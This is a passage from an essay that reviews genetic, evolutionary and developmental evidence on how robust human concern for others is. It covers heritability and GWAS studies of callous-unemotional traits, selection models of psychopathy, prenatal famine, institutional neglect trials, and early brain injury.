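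Genes affect how CU traits change with age as well as where they start. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) followed 8,958 TEDS twin pairs from age 7 to 16 in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*. Differences in the traits' baseline level were 76.5% heritable, and differences in how they changed were 43.6% heritable. So children don't simply converge on one outcome from different starting points, although this again doesn't show how far apart they end up.

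### The missing genes

Researchers can also estimate heritability from the DNA of thousands of unrelated people, by testing whether pairs who are very slightly more alike genetically are also more alike in the trait. Viding and colleagues did this with 2,930 of the TEDS children, using the same ratings as in their twin analysis. The estimate was 0.07, compared with 0.64 from twins, and didn't differ significantly from zero.

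The method only counts common genetic variants whose effects add up, so it should give a lower figure than a twin study. But the gap for CU traits was unusually wide:

| Trait in TEDS | Twin estimate | DNA estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Intelligence | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| CU traits | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Viding and colleagues write that the true DNA figure is very probably below 20%. But their standard error is 0.12, so the usual 95% interval reaches about 31%, which is still less than half of the twin estimate.

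Twin studies may overestimate heritability, in which case some of the missing heritability never existed. Some may come from combinations of variants that have effects together that they don't have apart. In that case, fraternal twins should be less than half as alike as identical twins, but here they were almost exactly half as alike. The rest may come from variants too rare for the DNA method to detect, which matters for the question of selection because selection keeps harmful variants rare.

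The same team searched for individual genetic variants using a genome-wide association study, which tests hundreds of thousands of positions in the DNA for a link with a trait. Researchers require very strong evidence at each position because so many tests would otherwise produce false positives. None of the 1.7 million positions that Viding and colleagues tested met this standard. However, the sample was small for this purpose, with only about an even chance of detecting a variant that explained 1% of the differences between children, and most variants explain far less.

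Larger studies have looked at antisocial behaviour, which is a poor measure of a lack of caring. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria*, summarise three earlier genome-wide studies. An Australian study of 4,816 people found no associated variants. A Finnish study of offenders found one after adding a second group. The largest study, with 85,359 people and another 8,058 to check the result, found an association near the gene FOXP2.

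Li and colleagues then counted the symptoms of antisocial personality disorder in 3,217 people with alcohol dependence and found one associated variant, near the gene SLCO3A1. Only two of their four groups had data on that variant. The symptoms they counted are also mostly about conduct. In the current diagnostic manual, a person needs three of seven adult features, and lack of remorse is only one of them, so someone who feels remorse can still qualify.

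Estimates of how much common genetic variants contribute to variation in antisocial behaviour differ widely. In *Exploring the genetic correlations of antisocial behaviour and life history traits*, Tielbeek, Barnes and colleagues (2018) estimated 2.9% from 31,968 people, while estimates from smaller, more uniform groups using another method averaged 35%. Tielbeek and colleagues pooled data on children and adults, and on aggression and other rule-breaking. The genetic correlation between the two halves of their data was 0.38 with a standard error of 0.48, so the halves may not have measured the same thing.

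None of this identifies a gene for caring. It does make it unlikely that any common variant has a large effect on CU traits.

### How many small effects make extremes rare

If a trait depends on many genes, extreme values are rare even without buffering. Suppose caring depends on $n$ genes, each comes in a helpful and an unhelpful version, and everyone has an even chance of getting either. Suppose also that people are severely uncaring if at least three quarters of their versions are unhelpful. With four genes, 31% of people are severely uncaring. With 20 genes it is 2%, and with 100 it is about one person in 3.5 million.

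In this model, bad luck with some genes tends to cancel good luck with others, as heads and tails do over many coin tosses, without any error being corrected. Having many genes therefore makes caring reliable when each contributes only a little. In the earlier model, losing any one of $n$ genes abolished caring, so more genes meant more people without it.

The calculation assumes that each gene matters less as the number of genes grows, treats the gene versions as independent, and ignores everything but genes. Still, if CU traits depend on a great many small effects, severe deficits should be uncommon. The argument from rarity relied on the need to explain why they are rare, and the calculation removes much of that need.

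With averaging, an unhelpful version of a gene does the same harm whatever other versions a person has, whereas with redundancy, losing one gene of a backup pair does no harm and losing both does a great deal. If most differences in caring came from people who had lost both genes of such a pair, fraternal twins would be only about a quarter as alike as identical twins, because a person's twin would have to inherit both losses. The TEDS twins don't show this pattern, which is mild evidence that backup genes don't produce the ordinary differences between children. There could still be a small number of people who have lost both genes of a pair.

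A trait shaped by many genetic variants with small effects can also be shaped by a few with large effects. Height depends on thousands of common variants, but a single mutation can still cause dwarfism. A mutation that abolished concern for others and left intelligence, memory and movement normal would be strong evidence that at least one part of caring isn't protected against mutation. A disorder that also caused intellectual disability would be much weaker evidence, because the loss of concern might result from general damage.

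Genome-wide association studies are the wrong tool for finding such a disorder. Viding and colleagues, for example, excluded measured variants with a frequency below 1%, but a mutation of this kind might occur in only a few families in the world. Clinicians could easily miss it too. A callous person with no other symptoms has little reason to see a geneticist, and a relative who noticed the pattern might attribute it to upbringing.

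### Does selection keep harmful variants rare?

Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and each settles at the frequency where selection removes it as fast as it arises. Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller argued in 2006 that this kind of balance explains why harmful, heritable mental disorders persist.

It is tempting to treat selection and buffering as rival explanations of why few people lack concern, but a simple model suggests that they are hard to separate. Let $u$ be the chance that a gene copy acquires a damaging mutation in one generation. Let $f$ be the fraction of carriers who develop a severe caring deficit, and $k$ the fraction by which the deficit reduces their number of children. The mutation costs an average carrier $fk$ of their children, so its frequency settles at about $u/(fk)$. Each person has two copies of the gene, which makes the share of people with the deficit

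$$f\times\frac{2u}{fk}=\frac{2u}{k}.$$

The fraction $f$ cancels out. Suppose that $u$ is one in 100,000 and $k$ is one half (both invented values). If every carrier develops the deficit, 4 people in 100,000 carry the mutation and all 4 are affected. If buffering protects nine carriers in ten, selection removes the mutation at a tenth of the rate, so the mutation builds up until 40 people in 100,000 carry it, of whom 4 are affected. With 50 such genes, about 0.2% of people would have the deficit in either case.

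Buffering against mutation need not make uncaring people any rarer in the long run, because it lets damaging variants accumulate among people who seem fine. This accumulation takes many generations, and it doesn't happen if the variants have other harmful effects that keep them rare. Children don't inherit brain-wiring errors caused by developmental noise or infection, so buffering against those errors would permanently reduce the number of affected people.

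The model works only if uncaring people have fewer children, because otherwise selection would not remove the genetic variants that contribute to uncaring. Viding and colleagues doubted that callous-unemotional (CU) traits are under such strong selection, and therefore that rare variants with large effects explain the missing heritability of these traits. They also pointed out that common variants account for much of schizophrenia, even though people with the disorder have fewer children than average.

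A heavy load of harmful mutations should also damage traits other than caring. If the same variants made people antisocial and unhealthy, antisocial behaviour and poor health would be genetically correlated. Tielbeek and Boutwell (2020), in *Exploring the Genomic Architectures of Health, Physical Traits and Antisocial Behavioral Outcomes*, tested for genetic correlations between antisocial behaviour and 71 traits, from birth weight to Parkinson's disease, and found none that survived correction for the number of tests. But their method relies on common variants, whereas this account is chiefly about rare ones, and many of their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate correlation.

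### Could a lack of concern pay?

Some researchers think selection has preserved psychopathy. On this view, a person who cheats and manipulates does well when nearly everyone else is trusting, but does worse as cheats become common, because cheats meet each other more often and other people grow wary. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. In a 1995 paper, Linda Mealey distinguished primary psychopathy, a fixed strategy that depends on genes and succeeds while it is rare, from secondary psychopathy, which is a response to circumstances.

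Such a strategy settles at the frequency where it does no better than honesty. Suppose that a cheat gains $g$ from every encounter with a cooperator and nothing from another cheat, and pays a constant cost $c$ in retaliation and lost friends. If a share $x$ of people are cheats, cheating pays as long as $g(1-x)$ is greater than $c$. The balance is at

$$x=1-\frac{c}{g}.$$

For 1% of people to be psychopaths, what they lose by cheating must be 99% of what they gain. If the loss were 90% of the gain, ten times as many people would be psychopaths. The predicted rate would be less sensitive to this ratio if people became much more suspicious as soon as cheats were slightly more common, but the theory would then need evidence about how suspicion changes as cheats become more common. The low rate of psychopathy is therefore weaker support for the theory than it first appears.

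*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) raises other objections. The standard examples of such strategies involve distinct types, like the large male bluegill sunfish that guard nests and the small ones that sneak in to mate. But psychopathic traits vary by degree and depend on many genes and on upbringing, so it's unclear who counts as using the strategy. There is also little evidence of fixed cheater types in highly social species. Ene and colleagues think it more likely that people adjust their behaviour to their surroundings.

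### Do uncaring people show signs of disturbed development?

If psychopathy resulted from damage, it should come with other signs that development went wrong, such as body asymmetry. The left and right sides of a body have the same genes and almost the same surroundings, so small random differences between, say, the ears come from disturbances that development failed to correct. Lalumière, Harris and Rice tested this prediction in 2001. According to *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021), they found that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer birth complications and more symmetrical bodies. Psychopathic offenders were about as symmetrical as men who weren't offenders, while other offenders were less symmetrical.

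Pullman, Lalumière and colleagues then looked at handedness. About one person in ten is left-handed, and the proportion is higher among people with schizophrenia and after some birth complications. The team pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the more psychopathic group had more people who were left-handed or used both hands.

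| Comparison | People | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other patients | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

On the same scale, the difference between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is 0.24. The community result can't rule out an effect of that size, and the result for patients could conceal almost anything. (In the community comparison, the team reduced the weight of one large study. Without this step, the difference was 0.14.)

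The result for the interpersonal and emotional traits alone is more relevant to caring. Offenders who scored higher on these traits were less often left-handed, with a difference of 0.27, which the team counts in favour of the adaptive view. But that figure excludes one study as an outlier, and that study had 420 of the 626 participants. Including it gives a difference of 0.10 in the other direction. Neither difference is statistically significant.

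The evidence leans against the idea that psychopathy usually results from general damage to development, but it doesn't show that psychopathy is an adaptation. If uncaring people are simply at the low end of a range that depends on many small effects, they should also have symmetrical bodies and ordinary births. Most very short people have both, and that isn't evidence that being short is a reproductive strategy. Comparisons with other offenders are also hard to interpret, because many prisoners have had difficult births or head injuries, and psychopaths may look healthy only by comparison.

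If a general buffer had failed in uncaring people, their bodies should also be less symmetrical. But a buffer specific to caring might fail without making the ears or hands less symmetrical. The tests are therefore evidence against general damage and the failure of a general buffer, but they provide little evidence about a buffer specific to caring.

### Do they have fewer children?

The number of children matters more directly, because it shows whether selection could be removing the variants at all. Ene and colleagues review several studies, with mixed results:

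| People studied | Result |
|---|---|
| Adults in the community | People with higher psychopathy scores had fewer children, among both men and women |
| Male convicts | Men with more interpersonal traits had more children, and men with more emotional or lifestyle traits had fewer |
| Adults past reproductive age | People with more interpersonal traits had more children but fewer grandchildren |
| Adults past reproductive age, in another study | People with more psychopathic traits had more children, and emotional coldness was the best predictor |

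Emotional coldness, the part of psychopathy closest to a caring deficit, is associated with fewer children among the convicts and more in the last group. Prison itself may reduce the number of children a man has. Other studies use proxies for reproductive success, such as number of sexual partners, which tend to increase with psychopathy. But where people use contraception, having more partners may not lead to more children, and the parents in these studies also report putting less into raising their children.

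Tielbeek and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with antisocial behaviour were also associated with having more children (a genetic correlation of 0.50) and with having the first child earlier (−0.64 with age at first birth). They call this result preliminary and expect the correlations to shrink in larger samples. Li and colleagues also linked antisocial symptoms to genetic scores for earlier parenthood.

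If these findings hold up, selection in recent generations has not been removing the common variants behind antisocial behaviour, and may even have favoured them slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that selection keeps uncaring people rare. However, impulsive people could have children earlier, and have more of them, without lacking concern for others. Fertility in modern Europe and America is also a poor guide to selection during most of human evolution, when a child with a neglectful parent was more likely to die.

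### What would point to buffering in particular?

Selection, averaging and a rare but advantageous strategy can each explain a low rate of uncaring people without buffering. Researchers looking for evidence of buffering would have to study people who carry damaging variants and still care about others.

If selection alone kept severe deficits of caring rare, a damaging variant would do its full harm in nearly everyone who had it, whereas if development buffered its effects, most carriers would be close to normal. A study could test this by using DNA to identify people with broken copies of genes that matter for attachment in animals, then measuring their concern for others. Recruiting patients or prisoners instead would miss the healthy carriers needed to tell the two explanations apart. Finding that most carriers are normal would not be enough to show buffering, though, because the gene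 may be unimportant for caring in humans.

A better test is whether the same variant does more harm after a second disturbance, such as another broken gene or a serious infection. Under averaging, the second disturbance adds its own harm but does not change the variant's effect. Under buffering, a variant that had no effect before can become harmful, as partial damage to the switch for sonic hedgehog did in mice that had already lost the nearby loop of DNA. This test also needs a measure of caring with fixed units, because otherwise two effects that simply add together could look like an interaction.

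Twins offer another test. If a disturbance weakened buffering, fraternal twins exposed to it should differ more because of their genes, and identical twins should differ more because of noise. Tomlinson and colleagues used the right kind of model, but they used anxiety as the sign that buffering had failed. That sign is doubtful because anxiety partly results from a child's genes and experiences. A disturbance with a known date and cause, such as very premature birth, would make the result much easier to interpret.

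## Does caring survive harm before birth and in early childhood?

Famines, orphanage stays and head injuries have known dates, so researchers can trace the people who went through them. To test buffering, they have to follow everyone who was exposed, including those who turned out well. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, started instead with 14 "affectionless" young people who had gone without steady care early in life (Frazier, Ferreira and Gonzales, 2019, *Born this way?*). He thought this had left them unable to see others as worth trusting or caring about. He may have been right about these 14, but a study that starts with uncaring people can't show how many other deprived children grew up kind.

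### Famine before birth

Between October 1944 and May 1945, the German army cut food supplies to the western Netherlands, and rations fell below 1,000 calories a day. Eighteen years later, the sons of women who had been pregnant that winter took a psychiatric examination for military service. In 1999, Richard Neugebauer, Hans Hoek and Ezra Susser used the examination records to study antisocial personality disorder. *The Effects of Famine on Prenatal Development* (Noller, 1999) summarises their main result, that men whose mothers had starved during the first six months of pregnancy had more than twice the usual risk of the diagnosis. Starvation in the last three months didn't raise the risk, and neither did a milder shortage.

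The absolute rate matters more here than the relative risk, because a doubled risk can still leave nearly everyone unaffected. *The association between prenatal famine, DNA methylation and mental disorders* (Eichenauer and Ehlert, 2023) gives the group sizes as 9,252 men exposed early in pregnancy, 5,058 exposed late and 45,007 not exposed before birth. *Prenatal Exposure to Famine and Risk for Development of Psychopathology in Adulthood* (Dana, Finik and colleagues, 2019) pooled the study of these men with another Dutch study on personality and found a relative risk of 2.31 after exposure in the first three months (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 3.92).

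The width of that interval gives a rough idea of how many men had the diagnosis. If there are $a$ cases among the exposed and $b$ among the unexposed, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}.$$

The interval implies a standard error of about 0.27. There were five times as many unexposed men as exposed men, and their risk was less than half as high, so the number of cases among unexposed men, $b$, should be about twice the number among exposed men, $a$. This makes $a$ about 20, or about one in 450 exposed men, compared with about one in 1,000 unexposed men.

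This is only a guess, because it treats the pooled figure as if it came from the antisocial study alone. Dana and colleagues also describe the comparison group differently, as the men exposed late in pregnancy. With that smaller group, the same calculation gives about 70 cases, or one man in 130. Either way, more than 99% of the men whose mothers starved early in pregnancy didn't receive the diagnosis. But army doctors with many recruits to examine probably missed some cases, and Eichenauer and Ehlert note that the doctors didn't use a standard method.

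If antisocial tendencies follow a normal curve, a small change could raise the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 450. The average could shift by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or the standard deviation could grow by about 9% while the average stayed the same. Only an increase in variation would suggest that famine had weakened a buffer, and counts of diagnoses can't show which change occurred.

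It is also unclear whether the famine affected concern for others, because a man can qualify as antisocial mainly through his behavior. In *Schizoid personality disorder after prenatal exposure to famine*, the other study that Dana and colleagues pooled, Hoek, Susser and colleagues looked at men who were emotionally detached and preferred to be alone. Schizoid personality disorder was also about twice as common after early exposure, but people who prefer to be alone may still care about others. Prenatal famine also raised the risk of psychotic disorders, depression and bipolar disorder, so any effect on caring was probably part of a wider disturbance.

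*Cohort profile*, a description of one of the Dutch famine studies, reports that tests of young conscripts found no effect of prenatal famine on IQ. A drop of a quarter of a standard deviation would be nearly four IQ points, which should be easy to detect among thousands of conscripts. The famine therefore seems to have slightly disturbed some products of brain development but not intelligence. Some of the worst-affected babies may have died before anyone could test them, though, in which case both results understate the harm.

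### Alcohol, tobacco and early birth

Heavy drinking in pregnancy can shrink a baby's brain and distort its structure. In 2004 Ann Streissguth and colleagues reported that, in a group of American adolescents and adults with fetal alcohol damage, more than half had been in trouble with the law. This would be a severe failure of buffering if law-breaking were a good measure of caring about others.

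But alcohol damage also impairs memory, planning and self-control, and clinicians often describe affected people as friendly and easily led. Someone who steals a car because a friend suggested it may be very sorry afterwards. Streissguth's patients had also been seen at a clinic, so they were probably worse off than most people whose mothers drank during pregnancy. And a parent who drinks heavily may pass on genes for impulsive behaviour and raise the child in a chaotic home. To find out how often prenatal alcohol exposure removes concern for others, researchers would have to measure concern in a large group of exposed children, including those who seem well.

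Children whose mothers smoked while pregnant break the law more often than other children. In 2010, Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues used Swedish records to test whether smoking was the cause. They compared siblings, who share many genes and usually a home, whose mother had smoked during one pregnancy and not another, or had smoked different amounts. Among these siblings, the association between smoking and later criminal convictions largely disappeared. Other differences between mothers who smoke and mothers who don't evidently affect their children's conduct more than the smoke does.

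Tobacco disturbs the fetus, since exposed children tend to weigh less at birth than their unexposed siblings. But this seems to have little lasting effect on conduct. Development may have compensated for the disturbance, or smoke may never have reached the parts of the brain that matter, leaving nothing to compensate for. The study counted convictions, so it would have missed any effect on concern for others that didn't lead to crime.

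Very preterm babies, born before 32 weeks, do much of their late fetal brain growth in an incubator. In 2011, Samantha Johnson and Neil Marlow described the usual pattern of later problems as more inattention, anxiety and difficulty with other children, without a matching rise in conduct disorder. Maureen Hack's team in Cleveland found in 2002 that young adults who had weighed very little at birth used alcohol and drugs less than others their age.

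Anxious parents may partly explain the sober habits, but the pattern still looks quite unlike psychopathy. Early birth may disturb social understanding more than concern for others. This is an inference, because studies of preterm children have mostly measured symptoms and conduct.

### A lottery in Bucharest

Institutions for abandoned children allow a better test because researchers there measured callous-unemotional (CU) traits directly. These institutions have few staff for large groups of children, so many people may feed and change a baby without any of them comforting it.

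Children raised away from their parents tend to score higher on CU traits. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 studies of children and young adults who had lived in institutions, foster homes or similar care, and most comparisons found higher scores in this group. But a child may enter care because a parent is violent or neglectful, and may have inherited some of that parent's traits. Families may also choose the healthiest or most responsive children to foster.

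The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with this problem by assigning children at random, as *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes. In 2001 the researchers began recruiting children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions. They excluded those with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually large or small head. They then drew names from a hat to place half of the remaining 136 with foster families that the team had found and trained, while the other half stayed in care as usual. Another 72 children, who lived with their own parents, served as a comparison.

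Any later difference between the two halves should be due to fostering or chance. The team didn't stop children from moving afterwards, but it kept comparing them by their original groups.

In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) assessed callous-unemotional (CU) traits when the children were nearly 13. They reached 95 of the 136 children who had started life in an institution and 50 of those who had never lived in one. The first group had higher CU scores. Boys who had gone to foster families scored lower than boys who had stayed in institutions, but foster care had no clear benefit for girls.

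With both sexes together, average scores didn't differ significantly between the fostered children and those left in care as usual. Yet Pasalich and colleagues found that the children left in care as usual were 7.2 times as likely to score above a high cut-off. We would expect this pattern if neglect had weakened a buffer. For instance, if both groups had the same average, and 1% of the fostered children and 7.2% of the others passed the cut-off, scores would be about 60% more spread out in the second group.

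Relying on that would be a mistake. The cut-off was two standard deviations above the sample average. On a normal curve, only about three of the 145 children would pass it, and the number was probably small even if the real scores were skewed. So the 7.2 depends on a handful of children. A benefit confined to boys could also obscure the difference in averages without any change in buffering.

The team also set the cut-off by the spread of the children's own scores, so it could not have shown that a large share of them had lost concern. The trial does show that neglect in infancy can affect CU traits ten years later, and that a family can undo part of the harm, at least for boys.

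Boys whose foster parents responded more to their distress at three and a half tended to be less callous at 12, and the foster parents' general warmth didn't explain this link. The researchers didn't assign responsiveness at random, though, and a boy who shows his distress clearly may be easier to comfort.

### Romanian children in English homes

The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, nearly all of them before the age of three and a half. All but 21 had lived in institutions. Social workers had approved the adoptive homes, so most of the children's hardship ended on a known date.

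*Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) reports on callous-unemotional traits at about age 15. Parents and adolescents each rated 24 statements from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 72. The parents' ratings averaged 26 and the adolescents' ratings of themselves averaged 20.

Pasalich and colleagues cite suggested cut-offs for "elevated" traits of 21 on parents' ratings and 24 on adolescents' own. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 65% of the adoptees were elevated according to their parents and about 31% according to themselves. These figures are high, but an elevated score is well below one that would suggest a lack of concern for others. Even the most callous fifth averaged only 47 out of 72 on their parents' ratings. A score of 54, three quarters of the maximum, would be more than two standard deviations above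 the average, so very few adoptees can have reached it. Most had probably kept a good deal of concern for others after a start in life far worse than ordinary neglect.

The study also measured conduct separately, and the results show that conduct can be a poor guide to caring. Among the fifth with the highest scores from parents, 19 of 22 had no conduct disorder (another passage in the paper has 25 of 27). Going by the adolescents' own answers, it was 24 of 25. An earlier follow-up, *Emotional difficulties in early adolescence following severe early deprivation* (Colvert, Rutter and colleagues), found that emotional difficulties had increased between the ages of 6 and 11 but conduct problems hadn't. Researchers who looked only at conduct could have concluded that caring had survived intact. The famine and smoking studies may have missed cold but law-abiding people in the same way.

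The most callous adoptees had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the others, although the difference came close to significance. A clear difference would be expected if neglect steadily reduced concern for others. The harm seems instead to have been concentrated in some of the children. Pasalich and colleagues describe a follow-up at about age 23, when some of those who had spent more than six months in an institution were still overfamiliar with strangers. This group had higher callous-unemotional (CU) traits than people who had been there just as long but weren't overfamiliar, and higher than people who had left within six months.

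No one knows why some children did so much better than others. The difference may have come from their genes, a kinder nurse or random variation in development.

One possible explanation for the link with overfamiliarity is that a child who treats everyone alike has nobody in particular to care about. Voles without the oxytocin receptor were also unusually friendly to strangers. But the link may not be general. In another study in the review, all 15 children who had both the overfamiliarity disorder and its opposite, in which a child doesn't seek comfort from anyone, had significant CU traits, while none of the five who were only overfamiliar did.

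A deprived child who seems callous might still have the capacity to care. Some researchers believe that abused or neglected children learn to switch off their feelings because the feelings are too painful. If so, their concern is suppressed rather than missing, and researchers who count them as failures of development would underestimate how robust caring is. These children should be anxious or unhappy underneath. A study of American adolescents in foster care found that the more callous ones were more anxious, depressed and lonely. But Kumsta and colleagues found no extra anxiety or depression among their most callous adoptees, so the explanation doesn't fit the Romanian children well.

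### Injury to the front of the brain

While neglect deprives a healthy brain of company, an injury can destroy part of the brain in a child who has a loving family. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, published by Steven Anderson and colleagues in 1999, described a woman and a man who had both suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy. This region behind the forehead helps people plan and weigh consequences. The woman was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old, and the man had a tumour removed when he was three months old.

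Both children seemed to recover well. They had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes. But both went on to lie and steal, and neither showed guilt. Punishment made little difference. Their siblings had no such problems. The woman later had a baby and dangerously neglected it, which is more direct evidence of missing concern than a criminal record would be. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, both reasoned like young children and thought mostly about avoiding punishment.

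People who injure the same region in adulthood often behave badly too. They make disastrous decisions and may seem cold or tactless. But they can usually still explain why it is wrong to hurt someone, which these two could not do well.

The study had only two patients, and it has the same problem as Bowlby's, because doctors are more likely to refer a child who steals and lies than one who recovers and behaves. It shows that early prefrontal damage can be followed by a severe deficit of caring, but not how often this happens.

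In *Arrested Development* (2014), Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues made a larger comparison of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the region, suffered either while growing up or in adulthood. Participants judged situations in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or harming another person. People with early damage, like people with psychopathy, were more willing than healthy people to approve of the selfish choice. Those with adult damage rejected it about as often as healthy people did. The group was still small. Because the cases were imaginary, the test measured moral judgement more directly than concern.

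The opposite happens with language. A young child who loses the main language areas on the left side of the brain often learns to talk well because other areas take over, while an adult with the same damage may never recover. If other areas could take over the work of the prefrontal cortex as easily, early damage should do less harm than late damage, but it seems to do more.

The most likely reason is that children use this region to learn to care about others, or at least to let that concern guide them. An adult has already learned this and can keep much of it after losing the region. The child's brain could still partly compensate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a child has done 10% of this learning by 15 months and an adult has done 95%. After the injury, the child's brain can make up half of the remaining learning by other means, while the adult's can make up none. The child ends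 up with 10% plus 45%, or 55%, and the adult still has 95%. So the comparison is evidence against full compensation, but it is compatible with a fair amount of partial compensation.

The pattern after early prefrontal damage also differs from the one in voles, which bonded better when they were born without the oxytocin receptor than when a drug blocked it in adulthood. A missing receptor leaves brain tissue in place, so the cells can develop in ways that compensate, whereas prefrontal damage destroys cells and their connections to many other regions. The results may also differ because the studies tested different things. A vole's preference for its mate involves much less learning than a person's sense of what others are owed.

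### Losing the amygdala

Early damage to the amygdala is one of the best tests of whether losing a large piece of the brain early in life can abolish caring. This almond-shaped structure deep in each side of the brain helps people and animals respond to threats and to signs of fear in others. Many researchers suspect that it works poorly in psychopathy.

David Amaral's group removed most of the amygdala on both sides in rhesus monkeys about two weeks old. In papers from 2001 and 2004, the group reported that the infants bonded with their mothers and spent more time than usual in contact with them. They were less afraid than normal of objects such as toy snakes, but more afraid of unfamiliar monkeys. After weaning, unlike other young monkeys, they no longer sought out their mothers when given a choice. The researchers suspected that the monkeys with amygdala damage didn't sense the danger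 that normally sends a young monkey to its mother. Monkeys that lost the amygdala as adults became unusually bold and friendly with others, so the timing of the damage changed the kind of effect as well as its size.

These experiments tested attachment and fear, so they can't show whether the monkeys cared how another animal felt. Human cases give more direct evidence. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare inherited disorder, can slowly fill the amygdala with calcium. It destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in an American woman known as S.M., probably in childhood. She has great trouble recognising fear in faces and rarely feels it, but researchers who have worked with her for years describe her as friendly and outgoing. She is a mother, and nobody has reported psychopathy in her.

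Concern may still be weaker in such people. In 2010 René Hurlemann and colleagues tested identical twin sisters with the disease. The twins could identify other people's feelings about as well as healthy women could, but they reported feeling less for those people. Psychopathy involves a similar gap between recognizing feelings and caring about them, but a far more severe one.

The twins also differed from each other, although they had the same genes and similar damage. Benjamin Becker and colleagues reported in 2012 that one twin recognised fearful faces normally and had a social circle of ordinary size, while the other did not. When the first twin saw a frightened face, parts of her cortex that respond to watching others act were unusually active. Other tissue may have taken over some of the amygdala's functions in her. This looks like degeneracy, and it evidently doesn't happen reliably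 even with identical genes.

Unlike surgery or a car accident, the disease works slowly, which may give the brain time to adjust. But the monkeys had no such time and still bonded with their mothers.

### What gets through

The table sets these disturbances beside one another. Its second column shows how little of the evidence concerns caring itself.

| Disturbance | Did researchers measure concern? | Did human ancestors often face it? | Result |
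|---|---|---|---|
| Famine early in pregnancy | No | Yes | Antisocial diagnosis more common but still rare |
| Heavy prenatal alcohol | Seldom | Probably not | Much trouble with the law, effect on concern unclear |
| Smoking in pregnancy | No | No | Little effect on convictions once siblings are compared |
| Very preterm birth | Seldom | Few such babies survived | More anxiety and social difficulty |
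| Institutional neglect | Yes | Probably not in this form | Higher CU traits, few extreme cases |
| Prefrontal damage in infancy | In a few patients | Few would have survived | Severe deficit in at least some |
| Early loss of the amygdala | In a few patients | No | Attachment survives, feeling for others may weaken |

The theory of decanalization predicts that people cope best with hardships their ancestors often faced. These results give it little support. Hunger is an ancient hardship, yet the Dutch famine raised the risk of an antisocial diagnosis. Tobacco smoke is new to human fetuses, yet it seems to have almost no effect on later conduct. One could reply that people seldom starved so suddenly or severely in the past, but then the famine's severity would explain the result as well as its novelty does.

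Severity matters to some extent. The milder food shortage had no measurable effect on antisocial diagnoses, and children who left an institution within six months did better than some who stayed longer. But losing the amygdala on both sides is about as severe as an injury to one structure can be, and people with this injury are much closer to normal than Anderson's two patients.

Timing also matters, but there is no single age at which caring is most vulnerable. Famine damaged personality when it struck early in pregnancy. Neglect may do most of its damage after the first six months of life, but children who left later had also been neglected for longer, so the effects of age and duration are hard to separate. Prefrontal injuries do more harm in childhood than in adulthood, while disrupting the oxytocin receptor in voles does more harm in adults.

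The outcome may depend more on what the child loses. A child in a poor institution has hardly anyone to care about or learn caring from. A child with prefrontal damage has a family, but may be unable to connect the family's distress with their own choices. Both children lack something that later learning depends on. The amygdala, by contrast, seems to be one of several sources of feeling for others, so the rest of the brain can partly do without it. In the bow tie, losing the amygdala would remove one input, while prefrontal damage would affect the narrow stage that many inputs pass through.

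That account rests on very few patients, and someone could have devised a different one to fit different results. But it does predict that if researchers followed every infant with prefrontal damage from the day of the injury, not just those who later got into trouble, a large share would grow up with little concern for others, even in good homes. If most turned out kind, Anderson's patients would be exceptions, and caring would be better protected than their histories suggest.

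## Do people have several independent routes to caring?

People who lose the amygdala in childhood can still grow up friendly, perhaps because feeling for others has more than one source. Someone may hold back from hurting another person because the sight of pain upsets them, because the victim is a friend, because they would feel guilty, or because they fear arrest. Caring has degeneracy, in the biological sense, if the other motives can compensate when one fails.

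A person can have several reasons to behave considerately but only one source of concern for others. Suppose a landlord mends his tenants' boiler because he is fond of them, because he wants good reviews, and because the council fines landlords who don't. If he stops being fond of them, his concern for them is gone, but he will still mend the boiler for the other two reasons. Nobody would notice the change until the reviews and the fines disappeared too. So evidence that good behaviour is robust doesn't show that concern for others for their own sake is robust too.

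### Seven candidates

| Route | How it works | What it can support directly |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at another's distress | Seeing someone in pain or fear is unpleasant | Concern, or a wish to get away |
| Attachment | A particular person's company and welfare become rewarding | Concern for that person |
| Guilt | Having harmed someone feels bad, and so does the thought of doing it | Restraint and making amends |
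| Wanting approval | Praise and liking are rewarding | Behaviour that other people admire |
| Fear of sanction | Punishment is unpleasant, so the person avoids what leads to it | Behaviour that escapes punishment |
| Learned norms | Rules picked up from others become habits | Customary good behaviour |
| Reasoning about fairness | The person sees no reason why their own interests should count for more | Concern for strangers, if the conclusion moves the person to act |

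Even the first route, distress at seeing someone suffer, doesn't guarantee concern, because walking away ends the distress as surely as helping does. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks. When leaving was easy, most students who thought she was very unlike them left, while most who thought she shared their interests and values offered to take her place.

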